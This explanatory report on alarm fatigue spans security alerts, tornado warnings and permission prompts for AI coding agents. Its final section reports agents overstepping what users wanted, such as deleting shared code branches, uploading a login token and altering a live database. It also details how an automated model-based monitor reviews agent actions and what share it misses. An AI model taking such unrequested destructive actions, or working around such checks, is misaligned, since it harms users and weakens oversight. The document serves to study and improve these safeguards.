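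By the second period the center had also begun to block some attackers automatically, which dealt with 45% of the alerts. About 13,800 alerts a day remained, or roughly 1,500 for each member of the team. At one minute per alert, each analyst would have needed more than 25 hours a day, so the team could not have read them all, however alert or trusting the analysts were.

The researchers sorted the 14.4 million alerts from the second period by cause:

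| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempts | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

The 0.01% figure, which Ndichu and colleagues also cite, makes attacks look easier to find than they were, because one attack accounted for 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts. The other two successful attacks in that period set off 13 alerts in total, or about one in every million alerts.

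The 49% figure also needs careful interpretation, because more than a third of the benign triggers were notices, such as logging failures and new addresses on the network, that had nothing to do with attacks. A refinery that followed ISA's definition would not call them alarms. Logging failures, security tests by outside companies, and partners' websites hosted on the center's own machines together produced about 94% of the benign triggers. As in the refineries, fixing a few sources could remove much of the load.

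Finding the sources of the alerts was laborious, however. The researchers worked through every category of alert with two of the center's analysts, and nearly a quarter of the alerts still had no clear cause. The address that attacked on the most days (573) belonged to a test scanner that a member of the security team had set up and not documented.

The noisiest attack shows how an alert can get lost for a few hours. At 3:42 a.m. on November 10, 2021, an attacker entered a database server through an account that had no password, without setting off an alert. The first alert came two minutes later, when the captured server began scanning other organizations' computers for weaknesses. An analyst recognized the attack at 7:11 and cut the server off. By then the attack had set off 1,100 alerts, compared with an average of 0.14 per machine in a four-hour period.

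Yang and colleagues don't say whether anyone looked at those alerts before 7:11. The center's other records suggest that staffing matters. More attacks began outside working hours than during them, but the team discovered most of the attacks during working hours, with a peak between 8 and 10 in the morning. It also discovered more on Mondays than on any other day.

### Attacks that set off no useful alert

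Eleven attacks succeeded during the years that the alert data cover. In seven, the monitoring tool's alerts led the team to the attack. In the other four, there was no relevant alert to find:

| Attack, each through a stolen account | Relevant alerts | All alerts that day | Who or what revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of login credentials | 0 | 55,499 | A user |
| Leak of data | 0 | 82,959 | Another party or tool |
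| Phishing emails | 0 | 134,847 | A user |
| Mining cryptocurrency on the center's computers | 0 | 31,438 | Another party or tool |

Suppressing every useless alert would not have helped the analysts catch these four. On the day of the phishing emails, it would have left them with an empty screen, which would have seemed reassuring. The tool monitored network traffic, and stealing a few credentials or sending a few emails doesn't create unusual traffic. An attacker who logs in with a valid password looks much like a researcher logging in from another country.

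Defending against such attacks takes either different information, such as records from the computers themselves, or a second login step that makes a stolen password useless. Sometimes it takes an additional alert. After the cryptocurrency case, the center wrote a rule for that behavior. When someone inside later used an account to mine Bitcoin, the rule produced one alert on a day with 24,921, and the team caught it.

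That case is evidence against the idea that a flood of useless alerts makes analysts miss everything. Analysts also found an attack behind 18 alerts on a day with more than 124,000. But the list of eleven contains only attacks that the center eventually discovered, so it would omit any intrusion that went unnoticed after an analyst ignored a true alert. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the alerts of unknown cause could include attacks the team missed. The study can therefore show that alerts are insufficient, but not how often fatigue makes analysts overlook them.

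### Exclusions that nobody removes

The usual remedy for a noisy rule is tuning, in which an analyst adds an exclusion that tells the software not to alert in a particular harmless case. One SigmaHQ rule alerts when someone deletes or disables important scheduled tasks on a Windows computer. Updates to Microsoft's antivirus program kept setting it off, so in December 2022 a maintainer excluded changes made by the computer's own account and recorded the reason. The rule does not specify when anyone should review the exclusion.

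Dhananjeyan and Kumaran traced such changes through nine years and 8,234 revisions of the collection. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. They estimate that about 87% of exclusions remain in force after three years. Exclusions lasted just as long on rules that were the collection's only coverage for an attack method, which suggests that nobody was prioritizing review of the riskiest ones.

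Exclusions accumulate for much the same reason as refinery alarms, except that here the easy step is silencing an alarm rather than adding one. Adding an exclusion takes a minute and stops an annoying alert, but removing one requires finding out why it exists, whether the harmless program is still in use and which alerts might return, and nobody is assigned to do that.

Unlike a leaking valve in an industrial plant, an attacker can also learn which alarms are suppressed and exploit the exclusions. Some exclusions cover a program in a protected system folder, where an intruder needs special privileges to add a file. Others cover any program with a certain name, so an intruder only has to use that name. Of the exclusions that refer to a file's location or name, 64% were easy to exploit. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest reviewing those first, particularly the broad ones. They also cite an earlier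 experiment in which researchers evaded nearly half of a set of widely used rules in a live company network.

These figures come from a public collection whose rules security teams adapt, so they don't show what exclusions look like inside a particular center. An old exclusion may be appropriate if the harmless program it covers is still running. On a hand-labeled sample, about 17% of the changes that the method counted as suppression were something else. Even so, the imbalance is large enough to justify giving each exclusion an expiry date, like the time limit on a shelved refinery alarm, so that someone has to decide whether to renew it.

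### Ranking alerts by risk

Risk-based alerting changes which alerts analysts read first without changing the detection rules. A crashing document reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic may each be harmless, but all three on one computer in one day may mean that someone has broken in and is taking data. The software scores such combinations, and analysts start with the highest scores.

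Companies have reported impressive results, including an 80% cut in alerts at one and a rise in the share of true alerts from 7% to 33% at another. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, call this evidence anecdotal and made the first systematic test. They scored alerts on five features:

- the severity level that the rule's author assigned
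- how many alerts the same computer or user had set off recently
- how many different rules those alerts came from
- how rare the type of alert was
- whether it came at irregular intervals, since automatic tasks tend to repeat on a schedule.

Each ranking's score was the chance that a randomly chosen true alert would rank above a randomly chosen false one. A random order scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Across eight sets of alerts, the combination of features averaged 0.92, compared with 0.87 for the best single feature and 0.72 for severity alone.

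A score of 0.92 means that, on average, 8% of false alerts rank above a true one. At the supercomputing center, which gets 13,800 alerts a day, about 1,100 false alerts would rank above a typical true one. Ranking by severity would put about 3,900 above it. These counts are only illustrative, because the scores come from other networks. An attack that triggers many alerts could also have one near the top of the list, and analysts need only one to discover the attack.

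The evidence is better than the companies' reports, but most of the data came from test networks with staged attacks, and nobody measured whether analysts who worked from the ranked list found more attacks. The features also suit some attacks better than others. The intruder who set off 1,100 alerts on one server would score high on volume, while the Bitcoin miner who set off a single alert could stand out only by its rarity. In Yang's data, all three attacks from the second period involved unusually rare alerts or combinations of alerts, but three cases are very few. Ranking alerts also cannot help analysts find attacks that trigger none.

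### Language models as first-line analysts

Software built on large language models can also do the first-line analyst's job of reading an alert, searching the logs and deciding whether to close or escalate it. Tsegai and colleagues tested five common ways of organizing this work, all with the same model, on 1,247 alerts recorded during a four-day attack on a test network. The attack accounted for 225 of the alerts, and each approach wrongly closed between 40% and 70% of those.

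The investigation records show some of the reasons. The software tended to treat an empty search result as evidence that the alert was harmless, although the search may have looked in the wrong place. In such cases, four of the five approaches closed at least 88% of the attack alerts. Asking the model to review its own decision made the results worse. One form of review corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 right ones, and another corrected 25 but reversed 132. The software also made about as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one, even though closing ends the investigation.

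The researchers then designed a system that separates these tasks. The first part gathers evidence and proposes a decision, the second challenges it without relying on the first part's reasoning, and the third decides, with a stricter standard of evidence for closing an alert. The system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to people.

That is a large improvement, but the test was easy. The researchers tested the system on the same alerts they had used to find the failures that guided its design. Two rules about web-server errors accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that escalated everything from those two rules would have missed only 2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms. In a real network, such errors often have harmless causes, and the model would have to distinguish these from attacks. Almost all of the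 attack alerts came from scans for weaknesses, which the supercomputing center would have counted as failed attempts unless the attacker got in.

Attack alerts also made up 18% of the sample, compared with 0.01% at the supercomputing center. The new system seems to have escalated about a dozen of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. With 13,800 alerts a day, that rate would spare the analysts almost 99% of the work but still give them about 160 false escalations daily, and on most days no true ones.

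Checking the alerts that the software closes would be even harder. If one alert in 10,000 belongs to an attack and the software wrongly closes 3% of those, about one closed alert in 320,000 is a mistake. Analysts who reread 100 closed alerts every day would find one such mistake about every nine years. A center could learn more by staging attacks on its own network at unannounced times and counting how many the software closes, as airports test their screeners with images of weapons.

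## Tornado warnings and the public's response to false alarms

Lim, Liu and Egnoto's *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) surveyed residents of southeastern US counties that had averaged two or three tornado warnings a year, whereas a security analyst may face more than a thousand alerts a day. Overload can't explain why someone ignores such rare warnings, and habituation probably doesn't either. The recipients have no training in judging alarms, but they can see afterwards whether a tornado came. The public can rarely check warnings about AI this way. If people learn to distrust warnings after false alarms in daily life, as they do in the laboratory, their response to tornado warnings should show it.

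### How forecasters issue a warning

The U.S. National Weather Service issues three kinds of tornado alert. Its Storm Prediction Center issues a watch for counties where tornadoes are possible. One of its 122 local forecast offices issues a warning for the area in a storm's path when a tornado seems imminent or is already on the ground. A tornado emergency is a rare, stronger alert for a severe threat to life.

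Forecasters base tornado warnings on radar, weather conditions, reports from the ground and sometimes instinct, according to *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015). Warnings reach people through television, sirens, phones and word of mouth. Officials advise people to take shelter at once, and those in cars or mobile homes to find a safer place.

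The National Weather Service office in Birmingham, Alabama, explains that raising the threshold for a warning causes more misses and shortens the lead time, the notice people get before a tornado arrives. Forecasters seem to have raised the threshold after the deadly tornadoes of spring 2011, including the one that struck Joplin, Missouri. In *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, which the Institute for Defense Analyses prepared for the Commerce Department's inspector general, Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025) report that more tornadoes then came without a warning and lead times shortened, while the share of false alarms fell slightly. They couldn't establish the cause but cite research suggesting that forecasters were trying to reduce false alarms.

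### What the false-alarm ratio counts

The Weather Service's official measure is

false-alarm ratio = warnings with no tornado / all warnings.

The false-alarm ratio is one minus the positive predictive value, which is not the same as a detector's false-alarm rate. The Weather Service aims for a ratio of 71% or less, and Bewley and colleagues found that it met this goal in 9 of the 12 fiscal years from 2011 to 2022. Roughly seven warnings in ten have therefore been false in recent years. Forecasters issue about 2,900 warnings a year, according to NOAA's *Severe weather warnings tornadoes*, so the goal allows about 2,060 false ones.

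A warning counts as correct if any tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force, even a weak one that crosses an empty field for a minute. It counts as false if the tornado touches down just after the warning expires or just outside the area, or if nobody can confirm a tornado.

Even a correct warning is uneventful for nearly everyone who receives it, because tornadoes are narrow. If a tornado is equally likely to strike anywhere in the warned area,

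chance that a warned home is hit = share of warnings that are true × area the tornado crosses / area warned.

A tornado 200 yards wide that travels 5 miles crosses about 0.57 square miles. If a warning covers a county of 1,000 square miles and 29% of warnings are followed by such a tornado, a given home has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of being hit per warning. A resident could therefore shelter for decades without a tornado reaching her home, even though nearly three in ten warnings are correct.

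Sheltering can still be worthwhile when a person under a warning has a 1 in 6,000 chance of being in the tornado's path. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million hours a year under warnings, time worth $2.7 billion, or about $11.50 an hour. At that rate, half an hour in the basement costs about $6. Sheltering is then worthwhile if it spares a person in the path an expected loss of more than about $35,000, which is plausible for a violent tornado but doubtful for a weak one. Of about 1,400 tornadoes a year, some 1,170 are rated EF0 or EF1 on the Enhanced Fujita (EF) scale, which runs up to EF5, and only 44 reach EF3 or higher.

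### Deaths where false alarms are common

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) provides the best evidence that false alarms lead to more deaths. The false-alarm ratio varies between regions, so the two economists tested whether tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio had recently been higher. Their model covered tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and controlled for factors such as the tornado's strength, how common tornadoes were in the area and how much advance warning people had.

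An increase of one standard deviation in the local false-alarm ratio, a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12 to 29% more deaths and 14 to 32% more injuries. With that increase, a tornado that would otherwise kill ten people would be expected to kill 11 to 13. The effect was about as large as that of lead time. Raising the warning threshold reduces false alarms but also shortens lead times, so much of the benefit could disappear. In a 2017 interview for The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, Simmons still saw merit in reducing false alarms.

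The main weakness is that Simmons and Sutter had no data on what people did when they heard the warnings. Areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier, and a model can adjust only for the differences it includes. Fewer than 1.5% of tornadoes kill anyone, according to NOAA's reply to Bewley's team, so a few very deadly ones can strongly influence the result. The data also predate the smaller warning areas that the Weather Service introduced in October 2007.

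### What people believe and what they do

Surveys can ask people directly about false alarms and sheltering. The two most detailed ones reached different conclusions about behavior:

| | Trainor and colleagues | Lim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 people, by phone | about 4,000 people, online |
| Place and time | 17 counties across the US, soon after storms or warnings in 2008–2010 | 12 southeastern states, summer 2016 |
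| Perceived frequency of false alarms | 65% chose 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 | Average of 39 on a scale from 0 ("never") to 100 |
| Actual false-alarm ratio | Over 50% in most areas | Average of 87% in participants' counties |
| Did the actual ratio predict the perceived one? | No, after adjustment for other factors | No |
| Did the actual ratio predict protective action? | Yes, people acted less where it was higher | No |

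People in both surveys seem to have greatly underestimated how often warnings are false. But respondents were not asked what share of warnings were false, so someone who remembers one false alarm in five years may reasonably rate them as rare, even if that was the only warning she received. Some participants also had a different idea of a false alarm. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that did not happen, 35% described a warning without good cause, and 7% mentioned a siren test or malfunction.

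Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found in *False Alarms and Missed Events* that people who perceived more false alarms or more missed tornadoes trusted the Weather Service less, and that people with less trust were less likely to say they would respond to a future warning. This fits the cry-wolf explanation, but the study measured what people intended to do, not what they did. In Trainor's survey about a recent storm, people who trusted their local weather providers more also perceived fewer false alarms, but trust did not significantly predict whether they had acted. Because missed tornadoes also lower trust, forecasters can't protect their credibility just by issuing fewer warnings.

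### Why the studies disagree

In Trainor's model, the odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower when a county's false alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher. Lim's surveys found no such decline, and their margins of error allow for a drop of about 6% at most, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

Trainor's result is less precise than it looks. The false-alarm ratio was the same for everyone in a county, so the comparison is effectively between 17 counties rather than 804 people. Any other difference between those counties or their storms, such as how threatening the sky looked, could have produced the result. The ratio also covered the year of the storm, so it could include the warning that interviewers asked about. Only 11% of sampled households took part, and the researchers urged caution.

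Lim's surveys covered many more counties and compared people within the same state, but participants had to remember what they had done, possibly years earlier. "Action" could also mean collecting supplies. The survey results therefore don't rule out a smaller effect on sheltering itself.

Distrust doesn't explain Trainor's result well either. People in counties with more false alarms took less protective action, but they did not perceive significantly more false alarms. Habituation would have to develop from only a few warnings a year. A difference between the counties that the model left out seems at least as likely an explanation.

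Oddly, Lim and colleagues found that people who perceived more false alarms were slightly more likely to have acted, and so were people who thought alerts more accurate. One possible reason is that people who take warnings seriously also notice and remember the false ones. They also cite a study with the opposite result, in which Nebraska undergraduates who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter.

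Forecasters often blame complacency when people don't shelter. Morss and Ash point out that few researchers have checked whether people are complacent, and they and their colleagues interviewed 23 survivors of two deadly EF3 tornadoes to find out. Such interviews can show how people weighed the danger, but they leave out everyone who died, including any who died because they distrusted the warning.

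Together, this evidence makes a modest false-alarm effect plausible but doesn't establish one. The casualty study measures the outcome that matters but not how people responded to warnings, and the surveys measure those responses inconsistently. A better test would follow the same households through several warnings and record what they did each time.

### Near misses

When a tornado passes nearby, a resident may consider the warning correct because there was a tornado, or false because nothing happened to her. The Weather Service counts the warning as correct if the tornado touched down anywhere in the warned area. Some of Trainor's participants counted a funnel cloud that never touched the ground, or a storm that "goes another way", as a false alarm. But many thought the warning had been justified, and 2% said there was no such thing as a false alarm.

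Lim and colleagues cite interviews in which southern residents called any watch, warning or siren a false alarm if no tornado was clearly present. They also describe people who distinguished false alarms from near misses, in which a tornado occurred but changed direction or strength. No survey covered here compared people's responses to the next warning after a near miss with their responses after a storm that produced no tornado, so it isn't known whether people usually treat a near miss as a false alarm.

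A near miss could also reduce sheltering without reducing trust. When Lim's team asked people why they had not acted on an alert, 459 said they did not believe it was accurate, but 868 said previous experience indicated they were not in danger. A resident who has seen three tornadoes pass to the north may believe every warning and still expect the fourth tornado to miss her, and a lower false-alarm ratio would not change that expectation.

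People reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. About 58% agreed that false alarms made them more likely to listen to future warnings, although 44% also said they would be more critical of them. Because these answers concern hypothetical behavior, people may overstate how sensibly they would act.

### Smaller warning areas

Until October 2007, tornado warnings covered whole counties. Forecasters now warn an area along the storm's likely track. In the hypothetical county, reducing the warned area from 1,000 to 300 square miles would spare 70% of residents the warning if they were evenly spread. The chance that a warned home is hit would rise from 1 in 6,000 to about 1 in 1,800.

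The official ratio doesn't reflect this improvement. It could even get worse, because a tornado elsewhere in the county no longer makes the warning correct. The clearest benefit is the time saved. Neither of the two surveys could show whether people take a warning more seriously when it covers a smaller area, because both took place after the change.

### Stronger wording and probabilities

An impact-based warning describes the damage a tornado could do, with stronger wording for more dangerous storms. It resembles the alarms in Bustamante and Bliss's experiment that indicated how likely they were to be true, but it mainly conveys severity. Residents can then make the most effort to respond to the storms in which sheltering matters most.

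The approach depends on forecasters recognizing those storms. Only about 3% of tornadoes reach EF3, so strong wording about storms that have yet to produce a tornado would often prove wrong, and people might discount it too. Few studies have measured how the wording affects people's behavior. The official performance measures offer little help because they do not distinguish tornadoes by strength, as Sherburn, Nagele and Treadway (2024) point out in *Warning Performance Analytics through the Lens of a Tornado's Lifecycle*.

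Forecasters could also state the probability of a tornado, so that a warning of a 30% chance would not look like a mistake if no tornado came. People could then choose their own threshold for acting, and someone in a mobile home might leave at 10% while someone with a basement waited. In the best-known test of this idea, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had participants use a decision aid to decide whether to salt a town's roads against ice. Reducing the aid's false alarms slightly did not significantly change how often people followed its advice, but adding the probability of freezing improved both compliance and decisions. The participants had many trials and time to think, unlike a family with ten minutes' notice of a tornado.

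### Explaining a false alarm afterwards

Trainor and colleagues noted that the Weather Service had no way to tell the public that a warning had been false, or why. Forecasters review storms with emergency managers and broadcasters, but residents must draw their own conclusions. Explaining that a storm was rotating strongly but never produced a tornado could help the third of Trainor's participants who considered false alarms unjustified. None of these studies tested whether such an explanation would change how they responded to the next warning.

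Disclosing the official false alarm ratio might also backfire. Lim's participants thought about 65% of alerts were accurate, and the odds that they had acted rose by about 1.6% with each additional percentage point of perceived accuracy. If learning the official ratio lowered their estimate to 30%, and if the relationship were causal, the odds would fall by about 40%. Causality is a large assumption, but the estimate suggests that explanations should cover why a warning was reasonable as well as how often warnings are false.

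### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 evaluation found that the Weather Service had no data on how the public responds to its tornado warnings. Officials had planned to survey emergency managers and other partners, but Bewley's team judged that the survey's questions could not measure the public's response. The team recommended assessing how communication about tornado watches and warnings affects what people do, and NOAA agreed. Until that assessment is done, the agency can report its false-alarm ratio every year but will not know whether the ratio affects people's decisions to shelter.

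NOAA also told the evaluators that it was working on software that would suggest tornado probabilities to forecasters, and on "Threats-in-Motion", in which the warned area moves with the storm. In 2025 it moved its Warn-on-Forecast System, which predicts how storms will develop, into the Weather Service for demonstration. The system has already given lead times of up to two hours, according to NOAA National Severe Storms Laboratory's *2025 in a Flash* (2026), while the current goal is an average of 13 minutes.

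A two-hour warning would give people in mobile homes time to drive to a shelter. But forecasts that far ahead are less certain, so forecasters would have to warn larger areas or accept more false alarms to catch the same share of tornadoes. People are also unlikely to spend two hours in a bathroom or basement. With longer lead times, forecasters would therefore probably need to ask people to prepare first and shelter later.

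Funding for this work is uncertain. In 2026 the Trump administration again proposed eliminating NOAA's research arm, which includes the laboratory that developed Warn-on-Forecast. AIP, a US physics organization, reported that both parties objected at a congressional hearing. NOAA also told Congress that the radar network is at high risk of missing its availability target by 2030. The agency plans to replace the network, but if the radars fail more often before the replacement, forecasters will have less evidence and could miss more tornadoes, issue more false alarms, or both.

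## Permission prompts and monitoring alerts for AI agents

A programmer who works with an AI coding agent may face hundreds of permission prompts in a single session, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). By comparison, a resident of the southeastern US gets around 200 tornado warnings in a lifetime, at two or three a year.

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out programming tasks. It reads files, edits code, runs commands on the user's computer and uses the results to decide what to do next. Unlike a chatbot, it can cause damage directly, for example by deleting a database. Many agents therefore stop before certain actions and show the user the command, which she can approve or refuse.

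Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 post about the AI company's coding agent, describes mistakes made by agents inside the company. Agents had deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a live database. In another case, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name.

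Unlike a heart monitor, which sounds when a measurement looks dangerous, a permission prompt appears when an action is of a type that could be dangerous, even if the particular command is harmless. Probably very few prompts therefore involve a dangerous action. Like a drug warning, a prompt stops the work until the user responds, and approving it takes one click. Overload is less of a problem than in a control room because the agent waits for an answer, although some programmers run several agents at once.

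### What approval rates can show

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users of its agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When the agent presented whole plans for approval, users accepted only 61% of the plans. Anthropic acknowledged that most prompts are probably for safe commands, but thought the high acceptance rate suggests many users click through them reflexively.

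That may be true, but the approval rate alone doesn't prove it. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 prompts are dangerous. A careful user who refuses exactly those ten approves 99% of the prompts, while a careless user who refuses 30 at random approves 97% and will most likely stop none of the dangerous ones. As with doctors' overrides, the useful measure is how often people refuse the requests they should refuse, and it can't be calculated from usage records unless someone judges each command.

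The comparison with plans has a similar weakness. People reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so a 39% rejection rate suggests that many people read plans, but not that they would notice a dangerous one. The rise from 93% to 97% could reflect growing fatigue, or agents that propose fewer bad commands.

Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts wear people down. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Some of those users may have been working on a machine where an agent could do little damage, but the rules resemble the exclusions that security teams add to a noisy alert and seldom remove.

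Developers also admit to approving actions without a close look. In the 2026 survey *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 62% of respondents were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands. Yet among respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. This is partly sensible, since developers can check code at any time before using it, but a deletion has to be checked before it runs.

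Of the 147 respondents who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who knew of none. Knowing about these problems is unlikely to make people careless. The researchers suggest that heavy use could explain the link, since frequent users have more chances to learn of incidents and also more requests to approve in a hurry.

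Software that learns from its users' clicks could therefore misjudge what they want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a tool shouldn't assume that the user wants the same decision made automatically in future.

### Prompts that a careful reader can't judge

Some bad approvals aren't caused by inattention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyzed 290 user reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often called "YOLO mode" ("you only live once"). In 31, with some overlap, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

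The same command can also be safe in one project and harmful in another. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asks the agent to remove old build files and recompile the program, and the agent proposes the standard command. Whether it does damage depends on what the project's own files set it to delete. The researchers paired dangerous tasks with harmless ones that had the same request and command. Automatic reviewers that relied on the text blocked both alike. Reviewers that used the command's observed effects allowed less harm and blocked fewer harmless commands.

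A human who sees only the command has the same problem, and reading more slowly won't solve it. The Philadelphia nurses had a milder version of this problem with text messages that gave only a room number. A prompt that showed which files a command would delete, and whether the user could recover them, would give an attentive person something to judge.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

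Measuring how often people refuse dangerous commands requires knowing which commands are dangerous. For an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work with an AI agent in a test environment. The testers knew the experiment only as a coding study. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

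The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic check, which uses a language model to review the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The check alone stopped 800, and the person alone stopped 6. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
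| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the check and the people would have stopped 943 commands (137 + 800 + 6), or 89.6%. Adding a person to the check raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point. If people's refusals had been unrelated to the check's, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the check missed. They caught only 6, which suggests that those commands were also harder for people to recognize.

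Testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's catch rate stayed the same. This decline is consistent with alarm fatigue. Overload can't explain it, since testers answered one prompt at a time. They may have become habituated to the prompts, or learned that prompts in this environment were never worth refusing.

Other explanations are possible. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who had answered 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start, or may have had longer tasks and been in a hurry to finish. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester saw the command, or how many testers saw it late.

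Even if repetition caused the whole decline, it explains little of the overall failure, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command early in the session, before the study's own prompts could have caused much fatigue. Some may have already been in the habit of approving prompts in their daily work. Others may not have understood the command, or may have assumed that nothing could go wrong in a test environment that wasn't theirs.

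### How far to trust the result

Anthropic published the experiment in the article announcing that the automatic check was now the default for individual subscribers and small teams, so it had an interest in the result. It also built the check and decided which commands were clearly dangerous. Its staff could easily have unintentionally chosen the kinds of commands the check handles best.

The testers knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which should make people more careful. But they were not working on their own projects and had no files to lose, which could have made them less careful. A developer whose own work is at stake would probably do better than 13.6%, though nobody knows by how much.

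Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. A language model graded the harm. This comparison doesn't rely on an artificial test environment, but users chose which mode to work in, and some choose manual approval because the work is risky. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who turns the automatic mode off and verifies each action by hand when he works on live systems. Manual sessions could therefore contain more serious harm even if people reviewed commands as well as the software did.

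No one outside Anthropic seems to have repeated its experiment. The nearest comparison is a browser game in which players approve or refuse an agent's commands under time pressure. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analyzed more than 40,000 rounds and 409,000 decisions. Players missed about a third of the threats on average, but only 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones. About 35% of players caught every threat, though many did so partly by refusing safe commands too. Only 21% caught every threat while refusing no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

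Players did far better than Anthropic's testers, probably because, as Wauters notes, the players knew they were looking for threats and about 34% of the commands were threats. Threats are rare in real work, and people doing visual searches miss more targets when targets are rare. The game shows that many people can recognize a dangerous command when they expect one, so ignorance is a less likely explanation for most of the misses in Anthropic's experiment. However, the two sets of commands may have differed in difficulty.

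Willison (2026), an independent software developer who writes about AI tools, accepted that people stop reading repeated prompts and that the automatic check is better than asking them constantly. He objected that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, a protection that doesn't depend on anyone paying attention.

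### Asking less often

If the effect of session length is real, fewer prompts should help. But the experiment suggests the benefit is limited, because even early in a session people caught only 17% of the dangerous commands. Cutting prompts might bring a tired user back to that rate, but she would still approve about five out of six dangerous commands.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated users who become more likely to approve with every prompt they see. The researchers had to assume how quickly this happens, and the ranking of policies changed with their assumptions. They concluded only that fewer prompts help if the important ones remain, which is also true of alarms in a refinery.

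The simplest way to reduce prompts is an "always allow" rule, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that such rules silently widen what an agent may do. A sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what the agent can reach, limits the possible damage and so reduces the need to ask, but only if someone configures it correctly. Anthropic adds that each new capability needs its own settings and that tasks requiring network access break the isolation.

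Users could also set permissions in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants set one standing rule for each category of consequence before a simulated day of work began. A user who forbids an agent to send files outside the company makes that decision once, when she isn't trying to finish something else, but the rule has to fit situations she hasn't yet seen.

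### Reviewing plans instead of steps

Some agents ask the user to approve a plan and then carry it out without asking about each step. A plan is written in ordinary language and there is usually only one per task, so reading it takes less effort than reading 50 commands. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage with them.

However, a plan doesn't tell the user exactly which commands the agent will run. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate versions of a program's code). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on his own computer. He could have approved a plan with that wording and still been surprised by the attempt. Reviewing plans lets people catch an agent that has misunderstood the task, but they need some other protection against a harmful step in a reasonable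 plan.

### Automatic review and what it misses

Anthropic's automatic check covers only some of an agent's actions. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading files, skip review, as do edits inside the project folder, because the user can normally undo them. A language model reviews the rest. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to make a bad decision.

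The review has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons more carefully, but only about actions that the first stage flagged. Anthropic tested both on 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
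| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubled the number of misses. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%.

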